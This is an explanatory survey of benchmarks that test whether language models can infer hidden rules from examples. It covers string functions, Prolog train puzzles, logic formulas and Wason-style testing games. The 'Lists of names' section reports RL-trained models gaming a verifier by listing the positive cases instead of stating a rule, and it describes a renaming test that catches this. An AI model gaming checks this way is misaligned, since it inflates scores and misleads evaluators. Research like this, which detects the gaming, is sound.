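Of the six input strings, only "ba" changes. Comparing a string's output with the output of the same string without its last letter shows what happened to that letter. "b" gives "b" and "ba" gives "bb", so an "a" after a "b" becomes "b". Likewise, "aa" shows that an "a" after an "a" stays the same, and "ab" and "bb" show that a "b" always stays the same. The one-letter strings cover the start of a string. With a window of 2, there are no other cases, so the six pairs determine the output of every longer string. For example, "baa" must become "bba", because the last "a" comes after an "a" in the input.

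The six pairs are sufficient to determine the rule only because the prompt also gives the type of function. A left-to-right, output-based function with the same rule gives the same six outputs but turns "baa" into "bbb", because the last a now comes after a b in the output. In the published version of their paper, Hua and colleagues describe a variant of the benchmark that withholds the type and the window, because they were worried that a model could otherwise apply a known learning algorithm. In that variant, the six pairs would no longer determine the rule.

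The sample grows quickly. For an input-based function with *n* letters and a window of *k*, it contains

*n* + *n*² + … + *n*^*k*

strings. That is 6 in the example above, but 340 with four letters and a window of 4.

### What o3-mini recovered

InductionBench scores models on recall, precision and compatibility. Recall is the share of the true rules that the model states, and precision is the share of its stated rules that are true. If there are three true rules and the model states four rules, two of which are true, its recall is 67% and its precision is 50%. For compatibility, a model gets credit for a function only if its rules reproduce every example in the prompt.

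With four letters and a window of 4, a rule can apply in 4⁴ = 256 contexts, each made up of a letter and the three before it. The number of ways to choose three of them is

(256 × 255 × 254) / 6 = 2,763,520

even before specifying what each letter becomes. The next table shows how OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the six models tested, did on functions with four letters and three rules. Each cell gives recall and then compatibility, in per cent:

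| Window | Sufficient pairs (input-based) | Input-based | Output-based, from the left | Output-based, from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 97 / 90 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 84 | 93 / 80 | 77 / 70 | 77 / 50 |
| 4 | 340 | 73 / 10 | 67 / 10 | 63 / 30 |

At a window of 4, o3-mini recovered 63% to 73% of the rules but fitted all the examples for only 10% to 30% of the functions. The other five models did not fit all the examples for any function. Of these, o1-mini, also a reasoning model, recovered 27% to 43% of the rules, and the four conventional models recovered 3% to 23%.

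These percentages are rough because there were only ten functions of each type at each window size, so a compatibility of 10% means one function. The all-or-nothing scoring partly explains the low compatibility, since a model with an independent 73% chance of finding each rule would find all three only 39% of the time.

The overall score depends heavily on how the problems are weighted. The benchmark's leaderboard has 1,080 problems with alphabets of five to eight letters, and gives more weight to problems with larger search spaces. A problem with eight letters and a window of 4 counts 164 times as much as one with five letters and a window of 2. o3-mini's average compatibility is 5.7% with these weights, but 33.9% when the same answers are weighted by the logarithms of those weights.

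### A wide window or a long list?

Hua and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with an elementary inductive task. The task is elementary for an algorithm, but a model has to read a long list without missing anything. A rule with a three-letter condition changes only one of the 340 strings in the sufficient sample, so a model that overlooks that string could be failing at attention rather than induction.

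The length of the list can't be the main problem, though. A window of 4 with two letters needs 30 pairs, while a window of 3 with four letters needs 84. Yet o3-mini fitted all the examples for only 9 of the 30 three-rule functions with the shorter list, and for 20 of the 30 with the longer one. Hua and colleagues found more generally that widening the window lowered the scores much more than enlarging the alphabet did. The hard part seems to be working out how much of the context matters, which is a real part of induction.

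The errors partly support this reading. When a model missed a rule, it most often found nothing resembling it. The next most common mistake was too short a condition, such as "after b" where the rule required "after ab". Models that found the right condition usually got the change right too.

### Why would more examples lower the score?

Average compatibility fell steeply when Hua and colleagues added new examples to sets that already determined the rule, although extra examples shouldn't do any harm. It was close to zero with four or five times the sufficient number. The scores in the table above come from prompts with twice the sufficient number, so they may understate what o3-mini can do with the smallest sufficient set.

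As a control, Hua and colleagues repeated the original examples to make the prompts equally long. Compatibility fell somewhat when the list was doubled but changed little with further repetition, so the extra length explains only a small part of the drop. They argue that a model really reasoning would do at least as well with more evidence, and that the models' inductive reasoning is fragile.

The models must have found the right function less often as examples were added. The drop can't be explained by compatibility becoming a stricter test, because any function of the stated type and window that fits the sufficient sample is already the right one and will fit every new example.

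A more serious alternative explanation is that new examples take more work to check, while repeated pairs need no further checking. For an input-based function, the sufficient sample already contains every string up to the length of the window, so every new example has to be longer and involves several contexts at once. A model might find the right rule, make a mistake in applying it to one of several hundred strings, and then give it up. The control doesn't rule out this kind of deductive error.

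The result shows that the models don't take the sensible approach of starting from the short strings and using the rest as a check, but it doesn't show that they can't generalise. Letting them test their rules by running code, or telling them which pairs are sufficient, would help separate the two explanations.

Hua and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B up to three solved problems about other functions, rather than extra examples of the same function. With two letters, a window of 2 and three input-based rules, three solved problems raised the model's compatibility from 20% to 70%. With a window of 4, compatibility stayed at zero.

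*PBEBench*, which also uses strings, reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Its hidden rule is a sequence of find-and-replace steps whose order matters. Replacing a with b and then b with c turns "ab" into "cc", while the reverse order gives "bc". Raising the number of examples from 5 to 50 slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's score and made little difference to gpt-oss-20b's.

Here the marking does become stricter. *PBEBench* accepts any sequence that reproduces the examples, and several sequences usually fit five examples. Its own explanation is that the information is spread more thinly in the long version, where each step changes only 14% of the examples, compared with 31% in the short version. The stricter marking and the thinner spread of information could both contribute.

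### Evidence from newer models

There seem to be no published InductionBench scores for models from 2026. On the easier version of *PBEBench*, with two to five steps, GPT-5 solved 72.4% of problems. On the harder version, it solved 94% of 10-step problems in one attempt, but only 44% of 20-step problems within four attempts. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

*CL-bench* (2026) includes problems that require a model to find laws in observational data. GPT-5.1 solved 16.8% of them, and most other models solved less than 12%. These tasks also require a lot of careful reading, so the low scores don't isolate induction the way InductionBench is meant to. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) applies InductionBench's main safeguard to text games by requiring that the demonstrations be sufficient to determine the rule.

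ARC-AGI-2 scores have risen steeply since 2025, so o3-mini's failures on InductionBench may not apply to newer models. Checking this would still require a new run of InductionBench, because ARC doesn't require models to state the rule.

### When written reasoning gets in the way

On InductionBench, both reasoning models beat all four conventional ones. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack games and asked for the rules. Each game combined ordinary rules with special ones the researchers had invented. For example, in one dice game, a roll with a prime total beats everything else.

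Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. The reasoning models did worse on the special rules in all four games. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

Three of the four reasoning models were small (a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok 3 Mini), and the conventional models were mostly much larger. The fourth, OpenAI's o3, was not small, so size can't explain all of the difference between the two groups. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the true rule and was also one of the models being tested, so it may have favoured answers phrased like its own.

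The transcripts also may not determine the rules. A chess transcript has 10 to 12 moves and gives only the squares where each piece started and finished. One special piece moves any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. If it appears three times, each time moving sideways and then two squares up, the rule "any distance sideways, then two up" fits as well as the true rule but would presumably count as wrong.

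To explain the reasoning models' failures, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. At each step the model poses a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its belief:

new error = (1 − *γα*) × old error − *γε*

Here *α* measures how well the question addresses what is still wrong, *ε* is random error in the answer, and *γ* is how far the model adjusts its belief. If *γ* is 0.5 and *α* is 1, each step halves the old error. If the question is misleading and *α* is −0.5, each step makes the old error 25% larger. A model can also go wrong by stopping too early or too late.

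They then sorted the failures of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini by hand. These are the ranges across the three models and four games:

| Kind of failure | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Asking the wrong smaller question | 3–14 |
| Misplaced arithmetic, for instance on card suits | 40–61 |
| Generalising from too few examples | 10–29 |
| Inventing a rule without support | 11–26 |
| Stopping too early or too late | 1–8 |

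Misplaced arithmetic is plausibly a prominent error with chess pieces and card suits. But many rules in dice and blackjack are about totals, primes or averages, so a model has to try some arithmetic to find them.

Jin and colleagues also claim to prove that there is always a best length of reasoning, after which more steps make things worse. Their own formula doesn't support this. When *α* and *γ* are constant, the expected squared error after *N* steps can be rearranged as

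*C* + (*b* − *C*)*ρ*^(2*N*)

where *b* is the initial squared error, *ρ* = 1 − *γα* lies between 0 and 1, and *C* is a constant that depends on the noise. As *N* grows, the error moves steadily from *b* towards *C* and never turns back. More steps either always help, by less and less, or always hurt. Very long reasoning may still be harmful in practice, but this argument doesn't show it, and stopping at the wrong time was in any case a rare cause of failure.

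Their remedy combines three measures. A template makes the model list the relevant objects, propose rules and then check them, worked examples steer it away from unnecessary arithmetic, and a 1,000-token limit keeps its reasoning short. Together these raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, although one measure alone sometimes worked better than all three. The template and worked examples may also help by hinting at what kind of rule to look for, information that InductionBench's prompt includes explicitly.

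A cleaner way to measure the effect of reasoning is to test the same model with and without it. *PBEBench* did this on its easier version, with these percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.8 | 41.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 36.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.7 | 35.8 |

Written reasoning clearly helped here, as o3-mini's lead on InductionBench suggests. The result probably differed in the games because their examples rule out fewer rules. On a string problem, a model can test a candidate rule on the examples and try another if it fails. Three chess moves rule out much less, so a model that considers many elaborate rules is likely to find a wrong one that fits by chance, whereas a model that answers at once may settle on the more natural rule. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by giving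 the same models longer transcripts.

More reasoning can also lower a score if the model runs out of tokens before it answers. *PBEBench* includes results for SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 problems whose hidden rules are logic programs. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from medium to high lowered its score from 52.5% to 47.2%. At high effort it ran out of tokens on 524 problems and solved 472 of the other 476. The problems it finished were probably the easier ones, but a larger token limit would presumably have raised its score.

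Having to state the rule may itself hurt performance. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) cites a finding by Goyal and Dan that models can do worse on linguistics olympiad problems when they have to put the rules into words. A model may use knowledge of how languages work that it can't fully state, much as a native speaker can form a plural correctly without being able to explain how.

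## How can a test tell a general rule from a list of cases?

A test has to check more than the labelled cases, because an answer that only lists those cases matches every label without stating a rule. It can rename the objects in the problem, try the answer on new cases, or measure the answer's length. InductionBench compares a model's rules directly with the true ones, which works for its narrow classes of rules. In a richer language, the same rule can be written in many ways, so tests usually run the model's answer and check the labels it produces.

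### Which trains go east?

Inductive logic programming is a field of AI, more than 30 years old, that looks for logical rules behind examples. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, give the standard definition. A problem consists of background facts, positive examples, negative examples and a set of allowed rules. A rule solves it if

- the facts and the rule together imply every positive example, and
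- the facts and the rule together imply no negative example.

A classic puzzle in the field is about trains. The facts describe each train's cars, the positive examples are trains going east, and the negative examples are trains going west. One possible rule, in Prolog, is

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This means that a train goes east if it has a red car.

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) turned the puzzle into SLR-Bench, which has 1,000 test problems in 20 levels and about 18,000 more for training. To make a problem, a program first creates a hidden rule. It then generates trains one at a time, uses the rule to work out which way each train goes, and keeps the train if the problem still needs one going that way. It stops when it has enough trains, with half going each way.

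In the first five levels, the eastbound and westbound trains differ only in what the rule mentions, so a model can find the relevant attribute by comparing them. From level 6, the trains are random, and a language model writes 30% of the rules. These can involve counting, such as "more green cars than yellow cars". The table shows how the problems grow, with the percentage that three OpenAI models solved:

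| Levels | Trains per problem | Conditions in the rule | GPT-4o | o4-mini, high effort | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2–6 | 1–2 | 93 | 98 | 99 |
| 6–10 | 6–12 | 1–3 | 29 | 96 | 93 |
| 11–15 | 14–22 | 2–5 | 2 | 40 | 74 |
| 16–20 | 24–32 | 4–5 | 0 | 21 | 45 |

A program marks each answer by adding the model's rule to the facts and checking whether together they imply "eastbound" for all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. Any rule that passes is counted as correct, even if it differs from the hidden one. About a fifth of o3's answers were not valid Prolog, often because long outputs ended in a broken or missing rule, so its score may understate how often it could find a correct rule. o3's reasoning was also expensive, at about $207 for the 1,000 problems, compared with about $20 for GPT-4o.

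Ordinary search programs do better than language models on the hardest levels. *ReaComp* (2026) describes one that tries short rules before longer ones. It solves 30% to 50% of problems at levels 16 to 20, where the accuracy of the language models in the same comparison collapses.

### Lists of names

Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer "train 0 is eastbound". Together with the facts, this implies the only positive example and doesn't imply the negative one, so it passes the check. This works on every problem of this kind, because a list of the positive examples implies those examples and nothing else. Only restricting the allowed rules can exclude such a list. SLR-Bench's instructions call for a general rule, but its original check didn't enforce this.

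*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) fixed this with a renaming test. The test runs the model's unchanged answer on a copy of the problem in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its colour, length and other attributes. "A train goes east if it has a red car" still gives the right labels, but "Train 0 is eastbound" doesn't, because no train in the copy is called train 0. An answer that passes on the original problem and fails on the copy must depend on the names.

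Among the models they tested, only some of those trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards gave such answers. (For OpenAI's models, this training is presumed.) The answers were much more common on the harder levels, with 458 on levels 11 to 20 and 40 on levels 1 to 10.

The next table shows how much this can distort a score. It gives the percentage of problems at levels 16 to 20 that each model solved under the renaming test, and what it would have scored under the original check:

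| Model | Renaming test | Original check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, would have come first by a wide margin under the original check, but it found a genuine rule for only 3% of the problems. The o3 score of 45% in the earlier table also comes from the original check, so some of the answers counted as correct may be lists of cases.

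GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of all the lists, so the totals reflect that small model more than reasoning models in general. GPT-5 gave only four in 1,000 problems, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model that certainly had this kind of training, gave none. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues also suggest that models may use extra reasoning to find shortcuts. GPT-5 mini gave no lists at low effort and 84 at high effort, but the share of hard problems for which it found a real rule also rose, from 8% to 44%.

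To test whether training was causing models to list cases instead of giving a general rule, researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench, changing only the check that decided the reward. With the original check, the model's scores on the original and renamed problems rose together for about 250 steps and then separated, with a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. With a check that used renamed problems, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that a weak check can teach a model to write lists, although it comes from one pair of runs with a fairly small model.

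Benterki and colleagues replaced the names of properties and relations with meaningless ones like "p1" before the model saw the problem, because a word like "parent" could hint at the rule. They gave 30 standard problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and a Prolog program reported which examples each proposed rule got wrong. All three models solved all 30 problems with both kinds of names. They averaged 1.4 to 1.7 rounds with ordinary names and 1.9 to 2.6 with meaningless ones, so the words helped a little but weren't necessary. However, these problems are well known, and a model might recognise one from its structure alone.

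### Lists of descriptions

A list of cases can describe each case instead of naming it. A model could write that a train goes east if it has a red car and two blue ones, or a single long green car, and so on, with one description for each eastbound train in the problem. This answer would still be correct if the trains were renamed, but it would probably fail on new trains.

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) studied this kind of answer with a benchmark whose formulas can't name objects. Each problem has several small worlds, usually with 5 to 12 objects each. Objects can have two properties and stand in two relations to one another. The benchmark writes these as letters, but they can be read as "big", "kind", "knows" and "likes". Some objects in each world are labelled, and the model must write one first-order logic formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world.

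Suppose the hidden formula is "*x* is big and knows someone", or

big(*x*) ∧ ∃*y* knows(*x*, *y*)

Batzoglou calls this the planted formula, because the generator chooses it first and uses it to label the worlds. INDUCTION has three versions of the task:

- Full observation (375 problems). The model sees every fact in 4 to 10 worlds, and its formula must give the right label to every object.
- Contrastive (200 problems). The formula must match 7 or 8 "yes" worlds exactly and must not exactly match any of 2 or 3 "no" worlds. For example, if every big person in the "yes" worlds knows someone, the simpler formula "*x* is big" fits them too. A "no" world can then label all its big people, including one who knows nobody. "*x* is big" matches that world exactly, so it fails.
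- Missing facts (200 problems). The problem hides a fifth of the facts about one or both relations. The formula passes if, in each world, there is some way of filling in the gaps that makes it match. If Alan is big and has the label, and the problem doesn't reveal whether he knows Bob, the solver may assume that he does.

The generator tries to exclude easy alternatives. For the full-observation problems, it keeps about 1,500 rival formulas and accepts a new world only if it rules out at least one rival that fits all the earlier worlds. It also discards problems that a single property or relation would solve.

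These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Solver | Full observation | Contrastive | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7 | 78.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7 | 82.5 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4 | 78.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 79.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| General symbolic search | 48.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 |
| Tuned symbolic search | 65.9 | – | – |

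Grok 4, a model from xAI, came first among the models on full observation even though it returned no usable formula for about a tenth of the problems. In this version, the first five models in the table solved 92% to 100% of the simplest problems and 0% to 16% of the hardest.

Both symbolic searches use the solver Z3 and have up to 30 minutes per problem. The tuned one starts with ready-made patterns for the kinds of formula common in the full-observation problems. The language models were not given this guidance, so the tuned search's lead doesn't show that symbolic search is better at induction in general.

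### What the length of a formula reveals

INDUCTION measures a formula's length by counting its symbols. In one problem, the planted formula has 15:

∀*y* (likes(*x*, *y*) → ∃*z* (likes(*y*, *z*) ∧ kind(*z*)))

In words, everyone whom *x* likes also likes someone kind. GPT-5.4 found exactly this formula. GPT-5.2 gave a 70-symbol formula that also fitted every world by combining conditions such as whether *x* likes themselves and whether anyone likes *x*. On a harder problem, GPT-5.2 gave a formula with 370 symbols, while the planted one had 15. Such long formulas are effectively lists of cases, with different conditions for different worlds.

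Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each full-observation problem and labelled them with the planted formula. He then took the formulas that had fitted the original worlds and measured how often they were right about every object in a new one. The table separates formulas at most one symbol longer than the planted one from all the longer ones, with the percentage of new worlds that they matched:

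| Model | Near the planted length or shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8 | 20.6 |

A rough calculation shows why length should matter. Suppose the worlds contain 80 people in total, and a wrong formula gives each person the right label with a probability of 70%. It then fits all of them by luck with probability 0.7⁸⁰, or about 4 in 10 trillion. But longer formulas are far more numerous. If there are 3^*n* different formulas with *n* symbols, the expected number that fit by luck is

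3^*n* × 0.7⁸⁰

This is about 0.000006 for 15 symbols and about 10²¹ for 70. The numbers are only illustrative, because real formulas overlap in meaning and their errors aren't independent. Still, a short formula is unlikely to fit by accident, while a long one easily could.

Difficulty might explain part of the gap in the table, since models may write long formulas mainly on hard problems. Batzoglou therefore compared different models' correct formulas for the same problem. He left out exact copies of the planted formula, which can't fail on the new worlds. On problems with both a compact formula and a bloated one (more than 25 symbols longer than the planted formula), the compact ones matched 86.9% of the new worlds and the bloated ones 12.5%. The compact formula did better on 92% of these problems and worse on 3%. When he compared the shortest and longest correct formulas without a length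 cutoff, the gap shrank to 36 points.

### More fits, few more rules

Newer models fit the examples much more often, but find the planted rule only slightly more often. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, gave several models 64 especially hard full-observation problems, with up to six attempts at each. The percentages are shares of all 64 problems:

| Model | Fits on first attempt | Fits within six attempts | Also right on all new worlds | Average length of formulas that fit |
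|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8 | 78.1 | 29.7 | 226 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5 | 56.2 | 28.1 | 160 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 16 |

GPT-5.6 Sol fitted the examples in more than twice as many problems as Grok 4.5, but on new worlds its lead shrank to three problems, 19 against 16. Most of its extra successes were long formulas that worked only for the worlds it had seen. A benchmark that checked only those worlds would greatly overstate the difference between the two models.

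Shortening a long formula with a program usually does not turn a list of cases into a general rule. Batzoglou tried this with a simplifier that removes parts of a formula as long as every label in the original worlds stays the same. Across all runs with the simplifier on these 64 problems, the average length fell from 128 to 98 symbols, but the share of formulas that were right on every new world rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%.

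In the follow-up, every formula no longer than the planted one was right on all the new worlds, compared with at most 1.7% of formulas more than 25 symbols longer than it. But when two formulas for the same problem were both longer than the planted one, the shorter did no better. Length is therefore a good sign of a general rule mainly when a formula is about as short as the true one. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true formula's length in advance, so testing a formula on new cases is a more useful check.

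### "Every" becomes "some"

When models fail on INDUCTION, they often replace a condition on every neighbour with a condition on some neighbour. Suppose Alan knows Bob, who is kind, and Charlie, who isn't. "Everyone *x* knows is kind" is false of Alan, but "*x* knows someone kind" is true of him. In a typical example from INDUCTION, the planted formula is

∀*y* (knows(*x*, *y*) → ∃*z* (likes(*y*, *z*) ∧ big(*z*)))

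which means that everyone *x* knows likes someone big. Models often answer with something like

∃*y* (knows(*x*, *y*) ∧ big(*y*))

which means only that *x* knows someone big.

Batzoglou counted these errors for three models in the version with missing facts. He looked at problems whose planted formula contains "every", and counted only answers that were wrong or more than 25 symbols too long. Between 70% (Grok 4) and 81% (GPT-5.2) of those answers used only "some". In one problem, the planted formula was a single condition on everyone *x* likes. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer that joined three descriptions with "or", each about particular people whom *x* knows or likes. The two kinds of failure are related, since a model that misses a condition on every neighbour can still cover the labelled people one group at a time.

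Problems that mix "every" and "some" are also much harder than those that need only "some". When facts were missing, GPT-5.2 found a reasonably short formula for 93.2% of the "some" problems and 25.3% of the mixed ones. With full observation, the figures were 41.1% and 9.8%. The mixed formulas usually place one of these words inside the scope of the other, which may explain some of the difficulty.

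### Is the planted formula the only right answer?

The main objection to judging answers by new worlds that the planted formula has labelled is underdetermination, meaning that more than one formula can fit the original worlds. One planted formula in INDUCTION picks out people who are neither big nor kind and who know someone big but not kind. Several models instead proposed a formula for people who are neither big nor kind and who like someone. It has 12 or 13 symbols instead of 20 and fits every world in the problem. Someone with only those worlds to go on would have good reason to prefer it. If it fails on a new world, it fails because the original worlds didn't contain enough information, and the model has made no mistake.

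GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of the problems in the contrastive version, but even its formulas near the planted length matched only 7.2% of new "yes" worlds. Across the ten models that Batzoglou compared, the match rate ranged from 7.2% to 16.7% for formulas near the planted length and from 1.4% to 9.3% for longer ones. Nearly all the correct answers were therefore different rules from the planted one.

The way the generator builds these problems helps explain this. It chooses "yes" worlds that two to four known rivals still fit, then adds "no" worlds to eliminate those rivals. But a formula avoids matching a "no" world if it gets just one object wrong, so each of these worlds rules out very little, and many formulas outside the generator's list of rivals can pass. The contrastive scores are therefore evidence that a model can find some rule that meets the conditions, but almost no evidence that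 it found the planted one.

The objection is much weaker for full observation, where formulas near the planted length matched between 77% and 98% of new worlds, depending on the model. The original worlds therefore usually contain enough information to settle the rule among short formulas. The longer formulas are not equally good explanations either. If several models' long formulas described real alternatives to the planted rule, we would expect at least some of them to have a short version, but the simplifier rarely found one.

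Preferring short rules is also risky when the examples are one-sided, as when "Everyone is green" was the shortest rule for Alan, Charlie and Dave. One of Benterki and colleagues' problems, about working out which variables in a computer program can refer to the same piece of memory, had no negative examples. GPT-5.4 Pro had a correct rule, but when asked to simplify its answer, it shortened the rule into a wrong one that still passed the check.

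## Can models choose the observations that would expose a wrong rule?

The best models can often choose observations that would expose a wrong rule, but not reliably. In INDUCTION, a solver that finds two formulas that fit the same worlds can't ask for another world where the formulas disagree. In a rule-discovery game, the model picks the cases itself and learns whether each one fits the hidden rule. These games go back to a 1960 psychology experiment.

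### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. The students wrote other sets of three numbers, heard whether each set fit, and announced the rule when they felt highly confident. The rule was "numbers in increasing order". Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", tried a few examples of it, and heard "yes" each time.

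Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. On average, they had tried eight sets of numbers, with 1.79 that broke their own hypothesis for every one that fitted it. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets, with 0.24 that broke their hypothesis for every one that fitted it.

Psychologists came to call this pattern confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that looking for cases that fit a hypothesis isn't always a mistake. They distinguish a positive test, which tries a case that fits the hypothesis, from a negative test, which tries one that doesn't. Suppose the hypothesis is "numbers that go up by two". Then 1, 3, 5 is a positive test and 4, 6, 12 is a negative one. Each of these true rules fits the original 2, 4, 6:

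| True rule | The hypothesis is | Answer to 1, 3, 5 | Answer to 4, 6, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | yes | yes (refutes it) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | no (refutes it) | no |
| Three even numbers | partly right | no (refutes it) | yes (refutes it) |

If the hypothesis is "numbers that go up by two" and the true rule is "increasing numbers", every positive test gets a "yes", because numbers that go up by two always increase. Only a negative test can expose the mistake, and some negative tests don't. For example, 6, 4, 2 would get a "no", just as the hypothesis predicts. If the true rule is instead "consecutive even numbers", negative tests can't expose the mistake, because any sequence that breaks the hypothesis also breaks the rule.

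Wason deliberately chose a rule for which positive tests would mislead. Klayman and Ha argue that such tests are often a good strategy under realistic conditions. For example, suppose the hypothesis and the true rule each cover 1% of all cases and have half of those cases in common. A random positive test then refutes the hypothesis 50% of the time, and a random negative test only about 0.5% of the time.

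### A hundred games with words

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the original task. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animal".

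On each turn, the player either guesses the rule or proposes three new items, along with its current hypothesis and reasons. A separate copy of the same model is given the rule and judges whether all three items fit it, or whether the guess is right. A wrong guess uses up a turn, and the game ends after 20 turns.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. Among the instruction-tuned models, which don't reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-V3.1 won the most, 41%, and the others won 33% to 35%. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B (21%) and GPT-5-Nano (12%), won fewer games than all the instruction-tuned ones.

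Models that made more positive tests generally won fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.779. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 66% to 82% of the instruction-tuned models' tests. However, GPT-OSS-20B had an even lower share, 24%, but won fewer games than GPT-5.2-Chat.

The design of the games favours negative tests. The starting items always come from a subcategory of the hidden rule, so the player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues say they chose this setup because scientists have often had to replace a narrow theory with a broader one. But it gives an advantage to a model that always tests outside its hypothesis, even if the model can't tell when such tests are useful. Finding out whether models can choose the right kind of test would also require games in which the first hypothesis is too broad.

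### Can the judge be trusted?

The judges' verdicts matched a human annotator's about 85% to 95% of the time for most models. After correction for chance agreement, the scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Every model judged its own games, so a model that played poorly could also have judged poorly.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to separate the two with a statistical model of all 1,200 games. Going from no positive tests to only positive tests cut the odds of winning to about 1/63, while a judge's error had no clear effect. But the annotator checked only one randomly chosen test and one guess per game. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and gives ten verdicts in a game. The chance of at least one error is

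1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

but two checks would find an error in only 19% of games. More than half of the games recorded as free of errors would then contain one. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that their measure probably overstates the judges' errors, but by this calculation it misses most of the affected games, and the true effect of bad verdicts could be considerably larger than their estimate.

Comparing players with similarly good judges gives better evidence that the judge doesn't decide the outcome. GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano both had agreement scores between 0.72 and 0.81 as judges, yet GLM-5 won 58% of its games and GPT-5-Nano won 12%.

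The judge also decided which tests counted as positive or negative, and the human checks didn't cover these labels. At least one looks wrong. In a game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed "chair, car, computer" while considering the rule "contains the letter 'o'". The judge labelled this a negative test. On the next turn, the player guessed that rule on the grounds that all three words contain an "o", so it had apparently expected them to fit. (Only "computer" does.)

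### Does asking for counterexamples help?

The correlation doesn't show that positive tests cause the losses, since stronger models may be better at everything. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for a causal effect by changing the instructions. Eleven model setups played a version of Wason's number game, stating a hypothesis and testing a triple in each of 45 rounds. One prompt told the model to pick a feature of an example and try a triple with the opposite feature. The other used "DAX" for triples that fit the rule and "MED" for all others, and asked for both rules. A positive test of the MED rule is a negative test of the DAX rule, so the model can look for counterexamples to the DAX rule while trying to confirm the MED rule.

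In the six setups with extended written reasoning, these prompts raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. In the other five, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

Negative tests are only part of the explanation, though. With QwQ-32B, the "opposites" prompt raised success from 50% to 59% while the ratio of negative to positive tests barely changed. Turning on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41%, even though the model went from running one negative test for every two positive ones to one for every seven. A model can evidently make up for one-sided tests by drawing better conclusions from the answers.

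### How a game goes wrong

Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare each hypothesis with the hidden rule. In games that models won, the hypothesis was usually too narrow and tended to widen towards the rule. In lost games, models more often moved to a hypothesis that covered only some of the cases that fit the rule, along with some that didn't. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns like this was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won games.

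For example, in the game with the letter "o", the hidden rule was "artifact" and the first items were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". GPT-5.2-Chat started well by testing electrical parts without coils, then "gear, spring, pulley", and both sets fit. It then guessed "tangible physical objects", which was too broad. On the next turn it considered the rule that every word has two syllables.

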